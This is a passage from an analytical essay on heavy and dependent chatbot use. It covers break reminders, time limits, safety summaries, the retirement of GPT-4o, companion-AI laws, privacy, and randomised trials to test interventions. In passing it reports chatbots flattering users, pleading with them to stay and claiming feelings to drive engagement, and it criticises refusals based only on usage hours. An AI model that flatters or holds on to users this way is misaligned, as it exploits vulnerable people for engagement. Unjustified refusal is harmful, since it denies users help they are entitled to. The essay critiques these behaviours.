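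*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the same point about older people, who can use conversational AI a similar amount for casual enjoyment, for some extra reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, defines dependence "not simply by frequency of use, but by what became secondary to it". The card game has become secondary for Martin, and sleep may have for Nadia, though only until the product ships.

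A developer needs to know what a person has given up, who else they can talk to and whether the heavy use is likely to end. Usage records contain little of this, but Nadia and Martin could answer all three questions in a minute.

### Changing the model for everyone

A developer can train a model to flatter less, claim no feelings and stop pleading with people to stay, and have it behave this way with everyone. The main advantage is that the change reaches someone like Martin before he becomes a heavy user, without anyone having to monitor users to identify him.

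Some evidence suggests that these behaviours matter. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, young adults who called themselves dependent said that a chatbot's support for their thoughts and feelings "somewhat increased" their use, while the others reported almost no effect. People may be poor judges of why they use something, but Kirk and colleagues also found in a randomised trial that a model's warmth affects attachment.

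The change could backfire, since attachment in that trial peaked at moderate warmth. Kirk and colleagues add that growing attachment isn't necessarily a bad sign, because it also deepens in healthy human relationships after the novelty wears off. A colder model might also be worse company for Martin without making him more likely to go back to his card game.

Users can also undo the change. After people complained that newer models lacked warmth, OpenAI added controls that let users choose a friendlier style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. This respects their choice, but the people most drawn to a warm model are presumably the most likely to turn the warmth up.

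### Reacting to what people say

The model can instead behave the same way with heavy users as with everyone else until someone says something worrying. If Martin writes that he has nobody else, it can ask about his friends, and Nadia would notice no difference.

Signs of dependence can be hard to distinguish from ordinary comfort-seeking. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, participants expressed dependence after confiding their problems and receiving support. One said it was sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". A supportive reply that a developer would want on a user's first evening may contribute to dependence by the fiftieth.

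OpenAI's test scores for emotional reliance have risen a great deal since 2025, but dependence on the chatbot itself may be harder to handle. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that the MIT lab that conducted the joint study with OpenAI found a later model much better in simulated mental health crises, though it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

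OpenAI has also switched models in the middle of conversations. In September 2025, its head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could do this when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. The second model may be safer, but Martin could feel as though his confidant leaves the room whenever he mentions his wife. If he learns to avoid the subject, the developer loses the signal it was using to decide when to switch.

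### Reacting to patterns over time

Each of Martin's messages might seem harmless on its own. The pattern emerges only over weeks, as he mentions the card game less and less, and a model that starts each conversation without memory of earlier ones can't detect it.

OpenAI addresses a related problem with "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that a separate model writes. ChatGPT consults them when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 30% to 42% or from 70% to 97%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

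The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for accuracy. The accuracy is good on average, but a wrong note can make ChatGPT more cautious in later conversations, and the user may not know why.

In May 2026, OpenAI said that this work covered only self-harm and harm to others. Extending it to dependence would be harder. A plan for suicide may be urgent for hours or days, so the company can keep its notes for a limited time. Martin's withdrawal from his friends takes months. To detect it, a system would have to store a good deal about his private life, and it would still wrongly flag many people because dependence is rare.

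### Reminders and time limits

Break reminders are easy to add and let the user decide whether to stop. ChatGPT has shown them in very long sessions since August 2025. No published trial appears to have tested whether reminders or compulsory time limits make chatbot users better off.

The closest evidence is about warnings triggered by particular replies. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people who said they used chatbots for at least an hour a day. A browser extension sent each exchange to a second AI model, which checked for problems such as overconfidence, flattery and claims to have human feelings. In the first week the extension only recorded the problems, and in the second it displayed a label under the reply.

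All but one of the 45 participants said the tool made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed less. They asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of the hidden warnings and 10.8% of the visible ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They also reported seeking other viewpoints less often in the second week. Participants may have relied on the tool instead of checking for themselves. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". That trust was not entirely justified, because in an earlier check against human labels, the second model correctly judged whether a conversation contained a problem only 75% of the time.

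Warnings that a chatbot was presenting itself as human-like were among the least popular. Participants rated 58% of them unhelpful, compared with 20% of warnings about overconfidence.

The study had no control group, and it paid participants up to $40 for rating the warnings, which must have made them more attentive. It also provides little evidence about Martin. Only one of about 1,100 conversations was mainly about mental health, and the researchers did not test whether anyone became less lonely or spent less time with a chatbot. The extension sent at most 12 recent messages for checking, so it could not have detected that someone was in their fifth hour of chatting.

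Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 commentary that reminding users a chatbot is not human could harm them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. People who form relationships with chatbots already know they aren't human, so they learn nothing new from the reminder. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding strengthens attachment, so the reminder could increase the attachment it is meant to reduce. It may also make someone who already feels isolated more aware that their only source of comfort isn't a person. In the most extreme case, the researchers fear, it could encourage a user to think of dying as a way to join the chatbot. They point to a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before suicide.

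The first part of the argument is convincing. The rest is plausible but untested, which the researchers more or less acknowledge by calling for studies of when to send reminders and when to withhold them. They also expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations. Nadia would presumably dismiss one and carry on. Telling a user that it's one in the morning and suggesting bed avoids the problem, because it doesn't bring up what the chatbot is.

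Time limits are more likely to reduce use, at least of the product that imposes them. With a limit of three hours a night, Nadia and Martin would each lose 42 hours over the three weeks. Nadia might miss her deadline or pay for a rival product. Martin might go to bed at eleven, or he might sit alone with the same thoughts. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes a teenager who reported a panic attack after waking to find the chatbot's site down. That is only one account, and an outage comes without warning, but a sudden lockout could feel similar.

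The evidence is better for limits that people set for themselves. In the phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, such limits reduced social media use, though without a clear gain in well-being. A developer could offer Martin one in the afternoon, when he is more likely to know what he wants than at half past midnight.

### Referral to people

*Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* gives a theoretical reason to steer users towards other people. Under power-dependence theory, people depend more on a source of something they need when they have fewer alternatives. Martin gets nearly all his company from the chatbot. If he went back to the card game, he would have several other sources of company and should depend on the chatbot less, even if the chatbot didn't change.

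The theory assumes the alternatives exist. A crisis line suits someone in danger but is not much use to a man who wants company, and telling someone to call a friend is unkind if they have no friends. A chatbot that has been told about the card game can do better by asking him who will be there this week and helping him write to them.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) sets out a way to classify how chatbots respond when people with suicidal thoughts turn down a referral. It records whether the reply admits a limit, such as being unable to check on the user tomorrow or call the emergency services, and whether it connects that limit to a reason for getting help from someone else. This distinction is useful because "I can't check on you tomorrow, but your sister can" gives the user a reason to call her, while "I'm only an AI" sounds like a brush-off.

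The most forceful kind of referral is for the company to contact someone itself. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might report imminent threats against others to the police but was not reporting self-harm, because the conversations are so private. It was considering letting users consent in advance to ChatGPT contacting a person of their choice in severe cases. That seems a reasonable compromise for emergencies, but it would be too heavy-handed for someone who has missed a few card games.

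### When companies withdrew a model people loved

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration, and removed it for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored it to paying users within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

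*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". So the sudden change hurt people like Nadia as well as people like Martin. Many users also objected to losing the choice, and Lai concludes that how a company makes such a change can matter as much as the result.

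The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts over eight months, but has the same bias. Neither study measured anyone's well-being before and after the change, so we don't know how many people it harmed or for how long.

OpenAI (2026) justified finally retiring GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that is a share of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, it is 800,000 people. Most users could not choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in twenty subscribed, the 0.1% would be 2% of subscribers. The figure is a good reason to stop maintaining an old model, but it does not measure how much those people relied on it.

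Many users said the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running 14 scripted conversations five times each with GPT-4o and two later models. A language model then scored the replies out of 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
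| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini had almost identical empathy scores. They differed most clearly in a conversation with a minor who was harming themselves, where GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was also more likely to give advice that, under the study's scoring, should have been left to professionals. The change users noticed may still have been real, because many of them had moved to larger models than GPT-5-mini, and empathy scores may not capture the humour or turns of phrase that made GPT-4o feel familiar.

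Users of companion apps had already reacted in similar ways. Lai describes research on Replika's removal of erotic role play in 2023, which some users experienced as the death of their companion. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues describe a Reddit user who had relied on a companion for over a year, felt rejected when an update made it distant, and left. Leaving may have been good for that person, but nobody followed up to find out.

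A developer shouldn't keep an unsafe model just because people love it. GPT-4o's weakness in recognising crises was a good reason to replace it. But the people hurt most by an abrupt replacement probably include the dependent users it is meant to protect. The company should therefore give more than two weeks' notice, let people try the new model alongside the old one, and help them move their conversation history.

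### What developers say they do

OpenAI's stated aim is for ChatGPT to be warm and helpful "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user", as Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour there, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. She ruled out giving it a fictional past, romantic interests or a fear of death. Since October 2025, the Model Spec, the company's rulebook for its models, has instructed them to support people's ties to the wider world, even when someone sees the model as a companion. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the rules are meant to benefit users, not to raise revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

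Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, so Nadia's reliance is fine unless she has said she wants to improve her skills. Claude may also give Martin emotional support, while showing that it cares about him having other sources of support. This test is better than counting hours because it depends on what the use is for. It is also hard to apply, since Martin may not know what he would endorse and isn't reflecting on it at one in the morning.

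Following either company's rules for how a model should behave can conflict with keeping users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers at OpenAI suggested break reminders after the company's study with MIT, published in March 2025. The researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Nothing came of the idea for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

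The colleagues had a point, since the study couldn't show that heavy use caused the problems. But a break reminder is a small change and easy to withdraw, so weak evidence should have been enough to justify trying one. The journalists also report that the flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had done well in tests partly because users were more likely to come back the next day. That October, as rivals gained ground, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Meeting that goal wouldn't necessarily create more people like Martin, but a team working towards it has little reason to want him to close the app.

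Companies already treat some groups differently, mainly by age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, and the company estimates users' ages to apply such protections. Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025, although they could still use other features, such as making stories. It doesn't appear to have published any study of how those teenagers fared.

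### What the laws require

New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation that they are not communicating with a human, though this opening notice is required no more than once a day. They must repeat the notice at least every three hours while the conversation continues. They must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

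California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Users harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

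China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft would require providers to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene when someone shows signs of addiction or extreme emotion. If a user clearly threatens suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. The draft would also bar providers from making the replacement of social contact a design goal and from preventing people from leaving a companion service.

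If Martin's chatbot counts as a companion, New York's rule would give him two notices a night, or 42 in three weeks, about something he already knows. California's timed reminders wouldn't apply to him because he is an adult. Only the Chinese draft would have the company assess whether he has become dependent, by monitoring his emotions.

The two US laws partly avoid the problem Nadia raises by covering companion products and excluding tools for purely technical or business use. That works if she uses a coding assistant and he uses a companion app, but less well if both use the same general chatbot.

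### Privacy, consent and unequal treatment

To know that Martin needs help, a company has to know that his wife has died, that he has stopped seeing his friends and that he is awake at one in the morning. He may never have told his doctor that much. WUWM (2026) notes that conversations with a chatbot lack the legal protection that covers what people tell doctors and lawyers. A record that labels him dependent could come out in a lawsuit or a data breach.

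How much consent a developer needs should depend on what the chatbot does. If someone describes a plan to kill themselves, the chatbot should respond at once, without asking permission first. But it should build a profile of someone's dependence over months only if the user chooses to switch that on, and the user should be able to read, correct and delete what it records. The drawback is that some of the people who most need this monitoring will refuse it, but secret monitoring could also drive people away from the one place where they talk honestly.

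Treating people differently can be reasonable. A good doctor gives two patients different advice, and Kempermann and colleagues found that the same chatbot answer could be safe for one person and unsafe for another. It becomes a problem when the reasons are hidden or inaccurate. Suppose Nadia and Martin both ask how much of a common sleeping pill they can safely take. If Martin has said that he doesn't want to wake up, a more careful answer is clearly right. But if the chatbot refuses him only because he has been online for 35 hours this week, it should refuse Nadia too, and neither refusal makes sense.

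Restrictions based on hours would also most affect people who have the best reasons for heavy use, such as someone who can't use their hands. A detector that works well only in English would miss some users who write in other languages. A company can reduce both problems by telling people when it has changed how the chatbot behaves with them and giving them a way to object.

### Checking a change by randomised rollout

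A developer that introduces break reminders for everyone on the same day can't reliably tell whether they worked, because use may fall that month simply because it is summer. It is better to recruit consenting heavy users and choose at random who gets the reminders now and who gets them in three months.

Less use is the wrong measure of success. Suppose a reminder leads 100 heavy users to cut their use by an hour a night. Thirty spend the hour with other people, 50 open a rival chatbot and 20 lie awake. The company records a fall of an hour per user, but time with people has risen by an average of only 18 minutes a night, and some users may be worse off. A change can also succeed when use rises, as it would if the chatbot persuaded Martin to return to his card game and he spent an extra half hour with it that week working out what to say.

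The main outcomes should therefore be time spent with other people and well-being, with loneliness and sleep measured alongside them. Human contact is worth measuring separately because, in the follow-up of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, people who spent less time with others in person also had lower well-being. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which compared Replika with word games over 21 days, shows how to collect such data. Participants answered weekly questions about loneliness and their social lives, and the researchers waited until the end to ask for their chat records so that people would talk naturally. A developer could do the same if people agreed to the experiment itself at the start.

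To detect an improvement of 0.1 SD, the trial needs about 1,570 people in each group, or perhaps 560 if it adjusts for well-being measured beforehand. These numbers assume that everyone in the reminder group sees the reminder. If only a tenth of them talk for long enough to see it, an effect of 0.1 SD on those people becomes 0.01 SD across the group, and the trial needs about 157,000 people in each group. The trial can avoid this by randomising people when they first qualify for a reminder, so that everyone it compares has reached the same point in a long session. Half then see the reminder, and for the other half the system only records that it would have appeared, much as the extension in the *Safety Nudges* study did in its first week.

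The developer should decide in advance to report results separately for people who were already isolated. A reminder might get Nadia to bed an hour earlier but leave Martin feeling more alone, and an average could hide that difference.
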